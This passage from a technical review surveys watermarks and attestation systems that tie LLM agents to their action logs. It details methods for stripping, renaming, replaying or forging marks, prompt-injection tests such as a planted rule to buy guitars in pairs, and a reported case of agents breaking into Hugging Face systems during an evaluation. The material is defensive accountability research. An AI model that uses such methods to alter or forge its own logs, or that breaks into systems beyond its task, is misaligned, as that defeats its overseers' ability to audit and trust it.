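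The tally channel added 11 to 12 log entries to an average ALFWorld task, or about one for every two steps the agent took, and about 0.7 entries to an average ToolBench task. The agent took about as many steps as it did without a watermark.

Gao and colleagues also measured how many unedited ToolBench trajectories a verifier must pool. The table gives the share of watermarked samples that each detector found at a 1% false positive rate:

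| Watermark | 1 trajectory | 10 trajectories | 50 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection channel | 8% | 62% | 100% |
| Tally channel | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Biased watermark | 3% | 56% | 100% |
| AgentMark | 13% | 100% | 100% |

On ALFWorld's longer tasks, the tally channel identified a single trajectory 85% to 86% of the time, slightly less often than the selection channel.

The attack tests used ToolBench only and pooled about 120 trajectories for each result. To simulate rewriting, a language model saw what the agent had observed, its options and its choice, then picked a different but plausible action to put in the log. This is a harsher test than paraphrasing. It also covers ground that An and colleagues left to future work when they tested SeqWM only against missing actions. The table gives each detector's *z*:

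| Watermark | Unedited | 70% of observations deleted | Every decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection channel | 11.34 | 4.06 | −3.51 |
| Tally channel | 14.34 | below 2 | 14.34 |
| Biased watermark | 7.09 | 2.80 | 0.29 |
| AgentMark | 15.85 | 8.67 | −4.04 |

The tally channel was the only one to survive complete rewriting, and its score stayed the same at every attack strength. AgentMark withstood deletion better than the selection channel. Partial rewriting was less destructive than the last column suggests. When the model rewrote 40% of the decisions, all four detectors still found the watermark in every test at a 1% false positive rate, but at 60%, the selection channel's detector found it in none.

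Both channels failed when the reseller deleted 70% of the observations and rewrote at least 60% of the decisions. Gao and colleagues describe this as essentially the only combination that defeats the watermark, but they base that on an average *z* above 2. At the stricter 1% threshold, the watermark was already unreliable at 50% deletion. When the reseller also rewrote at least 60% of the decisions, the selection channel never detected the watermark and the tally channel detected it in only 22% to 67% of tests. AgentMark did better than either channel against some mixed attacks. With 70% deletion and 40% rewriting, it succeeded in every test, while the selection channel succeeded in 67% and the tally channel in none.

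### Stripping the redundant records

In the tests, each decision normally produced one observation, so any second observation was a redundant record. A reseller could find these records without a key and delete only them. It therefore has no reason to delete 70% of all observations at random, which would ruin its own log.

Deleting the redundant records would remove about a third of the observations on ALFWorld without losing any information. Every group would then contain one observation and match its target about half the time, as in an unmarked log, so the tally's *z* would fall to around zero. Gao and colleagues classify the targeted removal of redundant records as a deletion attack, but they tested only random deletion. They also write that erasing the tally signal requires adding or deleting a decision. This conflicts with their definition of deletion, under which removing the redundant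 record reduces a group's count from two to one.

The reseller would still have to defeat the selection channel, but stripping the redundant records already weakens it. In the version that Gao and colleagues tested, a redundant record is part of the content that determines the next decision's keyed numbers, so removing the record spoils the evidence from that decision. They suggest a variant that would prevent this damage by ignoring redundant records.

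Renaming the tools could also defeat the detector, which computes its numbers from the tools' original names. It can't use "find_items" unless someone works out that this was "search_products". An expert may be able to match the names from the arguments and replies if the reseller uses one new name for each tool throughout, but may not if it gives several tools the same name.

Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a later watermark in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*. They detected it in 46 of 50 unedited ALFWorld logs, but in none after renaming the actions. Pooling five logs at a time didn't help. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* that a watermark is more resistant when its keyed numbers are based on groups of actions with similar meanings.

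Stripping and renaming together change the skeleton and corrupt most of the decisions, which meets both conditions of the joint-erasure theorem, but customers lose nothing they need. Gao and colleagues' conclusion that "laundering the log means corrupting the product" therefore holds for random deletion but probably not for this attack. Whether the reseller is caught depends on whether anyone has another record to compare with its log.

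### What the verifier needs besides the log

Gao and colleagues propose a consistency audit that compares the skeleton of the reseller's log with a record of what the agent executed. If groups 2 and 3 have two observations each in the execution record but only one each in the reseller's log, someone has removed entries. Comparing only the number of decisions would miss this, because stripping leaves every decision in place.

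Their experiments assume that this audit is available and don't test it. As they describe it, the provider supplies the execution record, but the provider has its own interest in the dispute and could invent or withhold the record. A hash anchored before the dispute would make the record more convincing.

A mismatch is also limited evidence. The reseller could reply that it deletes duplicate entries to save storage, which would be true of the redundant records. The audit would show that the log is incomplete, but not that the supplier's agent produced the output.

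If the verifier has a reliable execution record, she can run the detector on it, and the reseller's edits no longer matter. The most useful source might be a company that runs the tools. Its records may list the calls in order without showing which agent made them, and the selection channel could identify the agent. The tally channel wouldn't help, since redundant records never reach the tools.

The verifier also needs to know which actions were available at each decision, mainly so she can exclude decisions with only one option, which add noise but no evidence. Her list doesn't need to be perfect, because the selection score uses only the chosen action's keyed number.

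The tally channel depends on the task's identifier and on each group's number. If a reseller removes the identifier, Gao and colleagues rely on the provider's usage records to restore it. If the reseller deletes a whole decision, which their rules forbid, every later group gets the wrong number and matches only by chance. Rahaman and colleagues tested this kind of deletion on their own watermark. After erasing 30% of the steps, they detected the watermark in only 13 of 50 single logs, but could still identify the owner in 8 of 10 pools of five logs.

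### TrajMark

Gao also worked on TrajMark, which Zeng and colleagues designed for coding agents. It uses two marks. The first identifies the agent and should survive editing. The second should break if someone edits the log, revealing where the edit was made.

The durable mark works because a coding agent can often inspect a file in more than one way, for example by reading all of it or only a range of lines. The secret key selects about 30% of filenames. When the agent first inspects a selected file, the program chooses between two similar methods, and the choice encodes one equation about a six-bit identifier, which can distinguish 64 deployments of an agent. The mark adds no actions to the log. The equation depends on the filename, so inserting or deleting other actions doesn't disturb it, but renaming the file would.

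The verifier pools many trajectories and tries all 64 identifiers. She reaches a verdict only if at least ten filenames yield usable equations and one identifier fits them better than any other. Zeng and colleagues recovered the right identifier from all 27 batches of 50 coding tasks. When they randomly inserted, deleted or replaced 20% of the actions, the success rate stayed between 96.3% and 100%. At 50%, the lowest rate was 76.5%. An attacker who knew which actions carried the mark did more damage. Deleting 30% of those actions left only 10 of the 27 batches identifiable. All these tests used the same identifier, so they don't show directly that the other 63 work equally well.

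#### Locating an edit

The fragile mark consists of seals, which are extra read-only actions. The program adds one when the agent does something important, such as changing code or running tests, though several such actions in a row get only one seal. The key and the preceding segment of the log determine which of twelve kinds of read-only action the seal must be. If someone edits the segment but leaves the seal alone, the seal will be the wrong kind about eleven times out of twelve.

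After every two seals, the program adds another that covers both segments, and a final seal closes the log. An edit to a segment covered by two seals escapes both about once in 144 attempts. A log with *m* ordinary seals therefore contains

m + ⌊m/2⌋ + 1

seals in total, where ⌊*m*/2⌋ means half of *m*, rounded down. With SWE-agent, one of the three coding agents tested, this came to about seven extra actions per task, or 22% more. The seals had no visible effect on success: agents solved 26.9% of tasks with TrajMark and 26.3% without it.

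When Zeng and colleagues tried every eligible edit to a single action, TrajMark detected between 95.5% and 100% of them, depending on the agent and the model. For random single edits, it identified a region containing the edited action 95.8% of the time, but the median region was 15 actions long. The average log had about 41 actions, so an investigator would often have to read more than a third of it to find the edit.

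Detection was weakest with the OpenHands agent. When the team deleted half of the actions at random, TrajMark detected as few as 84.8% of the damaged logs. Deleting an important action together with its seal can leave no visible gap, and many OpenHands logs had no final seal to reveal the loss.

The seals cover only the order, type and target of important actions and the number of read-only actions of each kind, not the text those actions returned. If someone changed a test's output from "three tests failed" to "all tests passed" and left its recorded status alone, no seal would break. Someone could also present an old, genuine trajectory as the record of a new task.

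#### When a cryptographic log is better

Anyone with TrajMark's key can create a valid mark for any identifier, so the mark is weak evidence for a customer who doubts the supplier. A public-key signature avoids this problem.

Zeng and colleagues intend TrajMark for logs that have lost their signatures, such as public datasets, benchmark leaderboards, excerpts in papers and logs that another company has reformatted. Where the signatures survive, they recommend a cryptographic log, alone or with TrajMark.

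## Stopping others from forging or copying the mark

A dishonest reseller might want to add the supplier's mark to a log instead of removing it. Suppose a cheaper agent ordered the forty laptops, and the reseller wants the supplier to pay for them. If the reseller can edit the log until the supplier's detector finds the watermark, the supplier takes the blame for an order its agent never placed.

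A low false positive rate doesn't prevent this, because it only covers logs written by people who know nothing about the key. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, call this property soundness and distinguish it from unforgeability, which means that even someone who has seen many marked outputs can't produce a marked one that is very different from all of them. Unforgeability matters here because the reseller has seen every trajectory it resold. Rahaman and colleagues cite an attack on text watermarks that learned a watermark's rules for under $50 and then forged the watermark with an average success rate above 80%.

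A forger can learn which actions the mark makes more likely, splice together pieces of genuine logs, or replay a genuine log as the record of another task.

A forger can learn the watermark when its keyed numbers depend on a situation that recurs. For example, SeqWM's key favours the same next actions whenever the same three actions come before. A reseller with a few hundred logs can count which actions follow each three-action sequence and edit the cheaper agent's log to match. Preserving the probabilities of single decisions doesn't prevent this, because a keyed exponential race also repeats its choice when a situation recurs.

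Replay is even easier. The supplier's agent has probably placed many genuine orders through this reseller, so the reseller could take the log of an old order and change the quantity from one laptop to forty without disturbing the mark. Rahaman and colleagues don't count such edited copies as forgeries. In their scheme, a positive result means that a log contains steps by the owner's agent, not that every entry is genuine.

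### Semantic Behavioral Watermarking

Ji and colleagues designed Semantic Behavioral Watermarking to withstand both tool renaming and forgery. A publicly available encoder turns each tool's name and description into a list of numbers, so that tools with similar meanings get similar numbers. Ji and colleagues used these numbers to sort 2,128 ToolBench tools into 100 clusters. If a reseller renames "search_products" to "find_items", the tool usually stays in the same cluster.

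At each decision, whether a candidate action is green depends on the secret key, the candidate's cluster and the previous action's cluster. The program picks a green candidate 95% of the time, in proportion to the weights the model assigns to the candidates. Otherwise, or if no candidate is green, the agent takes the action to which the model assigns the highest probability. The detector counts the green actions and compares the total with the totals under 300 random keys, as in SeqWM.

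The table compares this method with a version of SeqWM that uses exact tool names. It gives the range of detection rates across five open models, at a 1% false positive rate. Each test pooled 20 trajectories on ToolBench or three on ALFWorld.

| Change to the log | ToolBench, exact names | ToolBench, clusters | ALFWorld, exact names | ALFWorld, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71–84% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
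| Actions renamed | 5–17% | 49–66% | 0–1% | 92–97% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% | 90–94% | 65–79% |
| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% | 0–1% | 48–56% |

Clusters help a lot against renaming but weaken the mark in other cases, because the key can't favour one candidate over another in the same cluster. On ToolBench, this left only 42% to 50% of the capacity that exact names provide. The watermark also changes what the agent does. In the ToolBench tests, the marked agent chose the unmarked agent's preferred action 72% to 83% of the time. The agents received no real replies from their tools, so these tests can't show how much the changes would harm a working agent.

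A verifier may be able to do without clusters by matching each renamed tool to the most similar original. Ji and colleagues did this with the encoder, then ran a detector based on exact names, and detection rose from 5% to 99%. Clusters reached 53% on the same data. The verifier needs a list of the original tools, and the new names and descriptions must still convey what the tools do.

#### Secret bins

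Clusters alone give no protection against forgery. In an attack that succeeded every time, the forger used the public encoder to compute the clusters, learned from a single marked trajectory which ones were green, and chose new actions from the green ones.

Ji and colleagues therefore replaced the public clusters with secret bins. The key generates *r* random planes that cut through the encoder's space. The program records which side of each plane an action lies on, and these *r* answers form the action's bucket. It then computes

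bin = Hash(key, bucket)

With 8 planes there are at most 256 buckets, and about 98% of the forger's new actions fell into one it had already seen. The forger could often guess a new action's colour from similar actions, and 21% of its forgeries passed. With 64 planes, fewer than 1% of new actions fell into a bucket it had already seen. The forgery success rate fell to 1.2% on ToolBench with one encoder, below the 1.9% false positive rate in the same test. Across the other five combinations of benchmark and encoder, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 9.2%, but in a repeat with more runs, all six rates were 5.5% or less. Ji and colleagues also proved that a forger can predict the colour of an unseen bucket no better than a coin toss, apart from a negligible chance of guessing the key.

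The renaming and forgery tests used different settings, and it may be hard to get both results with the same settings. If renaming a tool had a 5% chance of moving it across any given plane, the tool would stay in its bucket 66% of the time with 8 planes but only 4% of the time with 64.

#### Copied steps

Secret bins don't stop a forger who copies the supplier's marked steps, since there is nothing to guess. Ji and colleagues tested several ways of assembling a false log:

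| Method | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Drawing actions at the frequencies seen in marked logs | 1–2% |
| Copying steps and shuffling them (one model only) | 0% |
| Copying unbroken runs of steps | 62–94% |
| Chained replay | 76–98% |
| Genuine marked logs, for comparison | 88–98% |

In chained replay, the forger builds a new sequence of actions in which every consecutive pair appears somewhere in the supplier's logs. This preserves the mark, which depends on those pairs. Shuffling the actions would destroy the mark by breaking up the pairs.

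Forgeries passed less often when less of the log was copied. When copied runs made up three quarters of the log, 44% of forgeries passed, and when they made up half, 12% passed. But a forger who can submit three logs, each with a 44% chance of passing, has an 82% chance that at least one passes.

Making the mark depend on more of the agent's history weakens the original chained replay attack, but a forger who knows about the change can adapt by copying longer pieces. With two previous actions instead of one, the original attack's success rate fell from 93% to 8%, but the adapted attack succeeded 98% of the time. Even with five previous actions, the adapted attack succeeded 73% of the time. Longer histories also make the watermark more fragile. With three previous actions, detection after 30% deletion fell from 48% to 24%.

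Ji and colleagues consider chained replay unsolved. They didn't test whether the forged sequences could have been carried out. For example, a chained purchase might open a product page that no search had returned, which could be detected from the shop's records. They also suggest comparing a suspicious log with the owner's stored logs to find near-duplicates. This works only if the supplier kept its logs and the verifier trusts them.

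### AgentAnchor

Rahaman and colleagues' watermark, AgentAnchor, is designed to make old logs useless for forging new ones. Each trajectory gets a session identifier, a 128-bit value that must be new each time, like a nonce, but can be public. Leaving out two fixed labels, the key for each step is

step key = HMAC(secret key, session identifier ‖ recent observations)

An encoder sorts each observation into one of four clusters, and the formula uses the clusters of the latest three observations. Moderate rewording left about 91% of the step keys unchanged. A new session identifier changes all of them, so the reseller cannot use a preference learned in one session to predict those in another.

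The program uses the step key to divide the candidate actions into two groups and favours one of them. Its choice of group encodes one equation about an eight-bit identifier for the agent's owner. The program limits how far it changes the probabilities, but it could still raise the favoured group's chance from, for example, 50% to about 91%. Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that the marked agent performs as well as an unmarked one.

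#### The forgery test

To isolate the effect of the session identifier, the team used four kinds of key to reapply the watermark to recorded ALFWorld trajectories. A simulated forger studied 200 marked logs and edited 50 unmarked ones. The table shows how many of the 50 passed a test for the owner's mark, and how many the detector attributed to that owner when it searched all 256 possible identifiers.

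| What the key depends on | Passed | Attributed to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions, similar to AgentMark | 17 | 8 |
| Preceding actions, as in SeqWM | 9 | 4 |
| Recent observations | 41 | 21 |
| Recent observations and a fresh session identifier | 1 | 0 |

All four versions used AgentAnchor's method of marking and detection, so these figures compare kinds of key, not complete watermarks. The forger was also unusually well informed, because the logs it studied included marked versions of the tasks it was forging.

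Rahaman and colleagues proved that a forgery with a fresh identifier passes with a probability of at most about 0.1%, the threshold they set for the detector. In their 672 tests with fresh identifiers, one forgery passed. This is unsurprising, since the bound allows an average of up to 0.67 passes across that many tests, but it did not meet the criterion of zero passes they had set in advance.

The protection depends on fresh identifiers. When the forger had seen marked logs with the same identifiers as its targets, 44 of the 50 forgeries passed and the detector attributed 25 to the owner.

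#### When the detector abstains

AgentAnchor's detector may decline to name anyone. It attributes a log to an owner only if all of these conditions hold:

- The best-fitting identifier scores higher than the best one under almost every random key, with a p-value of at most 0.001.
- The log contains at least eight distinct equations, and together they determine all eight bits.
- No other identifier fits equally well.

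The detector repeats the search under every random key because the best match among 256 identifiers will often look convincing by chance. If the log fails these conditions but someone named a suspect before the test, the detector can still report evidence against that suspect. It abstains if that evidence is also too weak, or if the session identifier is missing or inconsistent.

On ALFWorld, the detector found the mark in 47 of 50 single trajectories and attributed 42 to the right owner. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products, it found the mark in 17 of 30 and attributed 13 correctly. It attributed none of these trajectories to a wrong owner and flagged no unmarked ones. With five trajectories pooled, it identified the owner in all ten groups on ALFWorld and all six on WebShop.

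The WebShop result is more relevant to a purchasing agent. The agent writes its search queries without using the key, so they carry no mark. Of the 17 trajectories that the detector couldn't attribute, 12 had too few usable equations.

#### What the verifier must trust

Someone other than the reseller has to issue and record the session identifiers. Rahaman and colleagues suggest the verifier, or the marketplace where the session starts. If the shop issued an identifier for the laptop order, the reseller couldn't reuse an old log with its original identifier, and the supplier's mark in that log wouldn't verify with the new one. But the reseller could send the new identifier to the supplier's agent with a request for one laptop, then change the quantity in the resulting log, so the shop should record the order along with the identifier.

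The detector also relies on the logged probabilities of the agent's actions. The proof against forgery holds even if these probabilities are false, but a reseller can alter them to hide a genuine mark. After one such attack, the detector found the mark in none of the 50 ALFWorld trajectories. Removing or replacing the session identifier had the same effect.

### Who should hold the key

Both designs assume that the forger doesn't have the secret key. As with TrajMark, anyone who has the key can fabricate a mark, including the supplier, which has money at stake in the dispute.

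If the supplier wanted to blame a rival for copying its agent, it could misreport the test result or write a marked log itself. It could also search for a key that happens to fit the rival's log. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, trying 1,000 random keys gives a 63% chance of at least one positive result. A supplier that wanted to disown the laptop order could run the test with a key its agent never used. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) notes that for text watermarks, a secret test isn't credible, but handing over the key risks a leak that would let others remove the mark.

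#### An independent key-holder

The supplier could give its key to a neutral party that runs the tests. This would stop the supplier from misreporting a result, but the neutral party, or anyone who stole the key from it, could forge the mark. The supplier would also keep a copy of the key, so it could still fabricate any log that nobody had anchored before the dispute.

AgentAnchor lets a trusted outsider act as verifier. For text, *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes an outside tester that doesn't need the key and measures the watermark's traces indirectly.

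#### Keys committed in advance

The supplier could also publish a timestamped hash of its key before deploying its agent. In a dispute, it would reveal the key to an auditor, who would check it against the hash. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) uses this method for chip layouts and explains that it "prevents retrospective key selection".

A claimant who commits only to the key can still change other parts of the test. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which concerns neural networks for graph data, proposes also committing to the detector, the threshold and the rule for combining several keys. The auditor then runs the specified test without retuning it or leaving out failures. If two claimants both pass, the result is inconclusive.

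A dishonest accuser can also prepare in advance. Timestamped commitments stop people from inventing a watermark after someone else's model appears and then claiming that the model is a copy of theirs. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) looks for false claims that succeed despite such commitments. A supplier of agents could commit to thousands of keys and reveal only the one that fits, unless the auditor requires it to disclose all of them.

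*MemMark* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents. It places a watermark in what an agent writes to its long-term memory, for example in its choice of which existing note to update. For each choice, it stores a hash of the candidates, their probabilities, the selected option and the keyed number. It collects these hashes in a Merkle tree for each session and signs the root. These commitments cover the agent's decisions, but the watermark key stays secret, so a verifier who wants to replay the keyed choices needs the key or has to trust someone who holds it.

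#### Detectors in trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A detector could run inside a TEE that holds the key and attests to the detector's program and result. *DAWN* (2019), which describes a watermark for recognising stolen models, suggests using a TEE as the judge in ownership disputes, along with public timestamped commitments. If the attestation included a hash of the key, a verifier could also check that the detector had used the committed key. The supplier could still fabricate marks unless the key never left trusted hardware, and that hardware would then also have to choose the agent's actions.

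PVMark achieves a similar result without trusted hardware. The owner publishes a commitment to its key, runs the detector and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the count of marked words is correct for the committed key. Duan and colleagues had to replace parts of the watermark because common hash functions such as SHA-256 didn't suit their proof systems. Gao and colleagues' watermark for agents uses HMAC-SHA512 and would probably need a similar change.

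An agent's log contains far fewer decisions than a text has words, so such a proof could be fairly small. For SeqWM, the owner would need to prove only the score under its real key, because the verifier could compute the scores under random keys herself.

#### Publicly checkable watermarks

Some text watermarks let anyone check for them. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, embed a digital signature in the text by generating candidate wordings until one encodes the right bits. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, point out that this works only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives. They conclude that no cryptographic watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once.

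In *DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the provider signs a short record in a public registry, and each word of the text adds weak evidence for that record, so the detector doesn't have to recover a whole signature from the text. In tests with 30 prompts per setting, the detector accepted 97% to 100% of marked texts after various kinds of editing and reuse, and rejected all the unmarked texts. However, a passage copied into another document still verifies. And if anyone can compute how strongly each word supports a record, a forger can write text that supports one the provider has already signed.

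*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses one neural network to create the mark and another to detect it, so the provider can publish the detector and keep the first network secret. Duan and colleagues object that an attacker could use the detector to train a copy of the secret network.

Milis and colleagues measured how much a public detector helps forgers. When it revealed a score for every token, up to 79% of their forgeries passed, but when it answered only yes or no, about 1% or fewer did. They propose splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing one. A forger who uses the public detector strengthens only the public half of the mark, and the provider can then notice the imbalance:

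T = public score − private score

A careful forger can keep *T* small, and 45% of the forgeries in the most successful such attack passed both tests. The split also doesn't help someone who distrusts the provider, because only the provider can run the second test.

Lin and colleagues designed a watermark that anyone can check and that tolerates replaced words. Text passes only if it closely resembles something the model wrote. A similar watermark for agents would not by itself reveal that someone had changed "one" to "forty" in a log, because the two versions are so alike. The design can also recover the original passage, which would help reveal such an edit, but Lin and colleagues present the design as a theoretical construction.

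| Remedy | What it prevents | Who could still fabricate a mark | Built for agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent key-holder | a misreported test | the provider and the key-holder | AgentAnchor allows for one |
| Key committed in advance | choosing a key to fit the log | the provider, and the auditor after seeing the key | partly: MemMark commits to decisions |
| Detector in a TEE | a misreported test, or a leak by the tester | the provider, if it has the key | no |
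| Zero-knowledge proof | a misreported test | the provider | no |
| Publicly checkable watermark | dependence on the provider's test | the signing-key holder; in some designs, other people | no |

An agent's actions leave little room for a publicly checkable signature. A common elliptic-curve signature has 512 bits, which would take about 20 household tasks or more than 100 tool-use tasks to embed at the rates AgentMark achieved. Even if every bit survived, the signature would cover the whole batch of tasks rather than one particular order within it.

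## Assembling the parts into one system

An agent may take too few actions to embed a full signature in them, but a log can hold one for every action. Engineers have begun to build systems that combine logs with attestation. These systems differ in what they measure, sign and record.

### The TRACE standard and its Trust Record

The most prominent attempt at a common format is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), which is unrelated to Gao and colleagues' watermark of the same name. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that the company OPAQUE had contributed the specification. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, helped to develop it. OPAQUE argues that a written policy does not prove which controls were in force during a run. Poireault (2026) reports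 in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that OPAQUE gave the example of an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a security evaluation, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

TRACE defines a signed file called a Trust Record. The specification's page on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, gives a full example and lists the existing standards that the format reuses:

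| Field | Contents | Existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | the format's version and the time of issue | EAT, a format for attestation claims |
| Subject | the agent's name | SPIFFE, which gives identities to running programs |
| Model | its developer, name and version, and a hash of its weights | AIBOM, a parts list for AI models |
| Runtime | the type of hardware, the measurement and a link for checking it | none listed |
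| Policy | a hash of the rules, their version and whether the runtime enforced them | none listed |
| Data class | how sensitive the data was | none listed |
| Tool transcript | a hash of the tool calls, and how many there were | MCP and A2A, protocols for calling tools and other agents |
| Build provenance | who built the software, and its hash | SLSA, a scheme for documenting software builds |
| Appraisal | a verifier's verdict and the policy behind it | EAR, a format for such verdicts |
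| Transparency | a link to an entry in a public registry | SCITT |
| Confirmation key | a public key whose private half the agent should hold | none listed |

In the laptop dispute, the transcript's hash would expose an edited list of tool calls, and the count would expose a missing call. But the Trust Record doesn't contain the transcript itself, so someone must also keep that. The example has no nonce, no hash of the agent's final answer and no field for the person who authorised the task. It includes a hash of Claude Sonnet 4.6's weights, which an agent that calls Claude over the internet can't compute and would have to get from Anthropic. A verifier should also compare the fields with each other. The example's time of issue is in June 2025, but its registry entry is dated June 2026, presumably by mistake.

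The page describes version 0.1.1, a developer preview whose format may change before version 1.0. It supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's H100 and OPAQUE's own platform. The software had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this is a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The Linux Foundation names companies that support TRACE but no customers that use it. The reference implementation is Confidential MCP, a program that enforces policies on tool calls inside protected hardware. According to Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0, Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*, OPAQUE launched Confidential MCP alongside its own commercial platform. The announcement gives no test results.

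### Systems that researchers have tested

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes checks for requests that pass between organisations. ATI first verifies the sender's key and certificate. It then compares the receiving agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions and checks each tool call against a set of rules. A signed hash chain records the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments.

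The tests covered 14 attacks on agents built from five models, usually with 75 trials per attack. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, or from 40% to 80% for the 11 attacks run at every stage. The result for model substitution is the most relevant to a reseller. Without ATI, every substitution succeeded, because the substitute model did its job and gave no sign of the swap. Checking the model stopped all of them. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, succeeded about as often as before. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

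ATI relies on the host to report what it is running, so a dishonest reseller could run a cheap agent and report the approved one. Its tests ran in a single simulated process, with no TEE or TPM. Because the log has no outside anchor, nobody would notice if someone deleted its last entries.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that guards against a dishonest host. Its core, the Trusted Agent Platform, runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and uses a confidential GPU for the model. The platform measures each agent, its model and its policy. After each request, it produces an attestation covering these measurements, the user's input, the result and a nonce. Its log uses a trusted counter so that the host can't restore an older copy unnoticed. Users receive the relevant log entries with their results.

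Omega also checks every tool call against limits that the agent can't change. In one test, a hidden instruction told the agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, but the policy allowed only one purchase call. A single call can order several items, so a customer who wanted only one would also need to limit the quantity.

For four types of attack, the success rate fell from 90–100% to zero. For a fifth type, Omega asked the user for confirmation, so blocking the attack depended on the user refusing. The researchers wrote a policy to suit each attack, so the tests show that a well-chosen policy works but not whether customers would think of one. Even when an attack was blocked, the agent didn't always complete its task. With the largest model, the agent made the correct tool call 99% of the time in normal use, 71% after an attacker had planted instructions, and 81% with the policy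 switched on.

Bodea and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that a valid attestation must come from a genuine copy of Omega if the hardware's own attestation works. But their prototype lacked the hardware barriers that should separate agents from the platform, and they tested it without the measured startup that the design depends on. Omega also doesn't defend against physical attacks, which matter if the reseller owns the server.

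An agent with approved software can still misbehave, for example by following instructions hidden in a file. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a system built for supercomputers that checks whether an agent's actions fit its authorised job. A signed profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the job needs, and limits how much data the agent may send. A monitor in the operating system's kernel watches what the agent does and signs a bundle of evidence every second. A central verifier compares the bundle with the profile, records its decision in a hash chain, and can slow down, suspend or end the job.

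AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. The delay mostly reflects the timing of the test, since the attacks began halfway through a one-second interval. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 7%.

AEGIS would be less useful for a purchase. An agent could place an order before the next bundle of evidence is due. The monitor tracks which address the agent contacts and how much data it sends, so an order for forty laptops would look much like an order for one. Li and colleagues also assume an honest kernel, but a reseller that runs its own server controls the kernel.

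| Design | Measures | Signs | Logs | Leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE standard | runtime, model and policy | one Trust Record | the hash and number of tool calls | nonce, final answer and authorisation (in the example) | preview specification |
| ATI | model, tools and system prompt | requests and log entries | allowed tool calls | defence against a dishonest host; an outside anchor | tested in simulation |
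| Omega | platform, GPU, agent, model, policy, input and result | an attestation for each result | agent events, tool calls and policy decisions | defence against physical attacks; an outside anchor | prototype tested without some of its protections |
| AEGIS | use of files, networks and tools | evidence every second | the verifier's decisions | the contents of encrypted orders; defence against a dishonest kernel | tested on one server and in simulation |

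None of the four includes a behavioural watermark. Gao and colleagues describe watermarking as one signal "alongside trusted execution environments, attestation, and authenticated logs", but they built and tested only the watermark. MemMark combines two of the parts, a watermark and a signed Merkle tree. No published system appears to combine all four parts, so the case for doing so has not been tested.

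### A combined build

The system below combines the published methods, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Before the first purchase, the supplier publishes its agent's code and reference measurement, and the parties agree on a verifier, such as the marketplace where the laptops are sold.

1. **Issue a session identifier.** The verifier creates a fresh 128-bit value, signs it together with the customer's limit of one laptop at $1,500, and keeps a copy. This value also serves as the nonce for the attestation.
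2. **Start the measured runtime.** The runtime creates a signing key inside the TEE. The hardware then attests to the runtime's measurement, the session identifier and the hash of the new public key.
3. **Choose each action with a sealed watermark key.** Sealing encrypts the key so that only the approved program on that hardware can read it. The runtime picks each action with a keyed exponential race, whose numbers depend on the watermark key, the session identifier and recent actions.
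4. **Log the action before carrying it out.** The runtime adds the chosen action to a hash chain, signs the entry with its attested key, and only then calls the tool. It logs the tool's reply in the same way.
5. **Send the log's root to an outsider.** Before an order or any other irreversible action, the runtime waits for the outsider's receipt. Otherwise, the host could cut the power just after the order went out and destroy the only record of it.
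6. **Store the available actions.** The runtime saves an encrypted list of the candidates and their probabilities, and includes its hash in the log entry. A detector can use the list later.

Steps 2 and 4 bind each action to an attestation. Sokolov points out in an IETF draft that without this link, an agent's record of its actions is only a self-report. The link doesn't extend to other companies' servers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, models outside tools and APIs as beyond the trusted boundary. If the model runs elsewhere, the runtime needs a separate proof of each reply, such as Grigor and colleagues' Web Proofs.

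| Link | Who could break it | What evidence remains |
|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | a verifier who reuses an old one | the outsider's receipts, which show when the log existed |
| Measured runtime | a host that defeats the TEE, or the chip vendor | the shop's records and any Web Proofs |
| Watermark key | a host that defeats the TEE, or a supplier with its own copy | the signed log, if its signing key is still safe |
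| Signed log entries | a record-holder who strips the signatures | the watermark, the verifier's copy of the identifier and the outsider's root |
| Outside root | an outsider who colludes with the host | the customer's copies of the receipts, and the shop's records |
| Stored actions | a record-holder who deletes them | the signed log, and a watermark test based on the agent's tool list |

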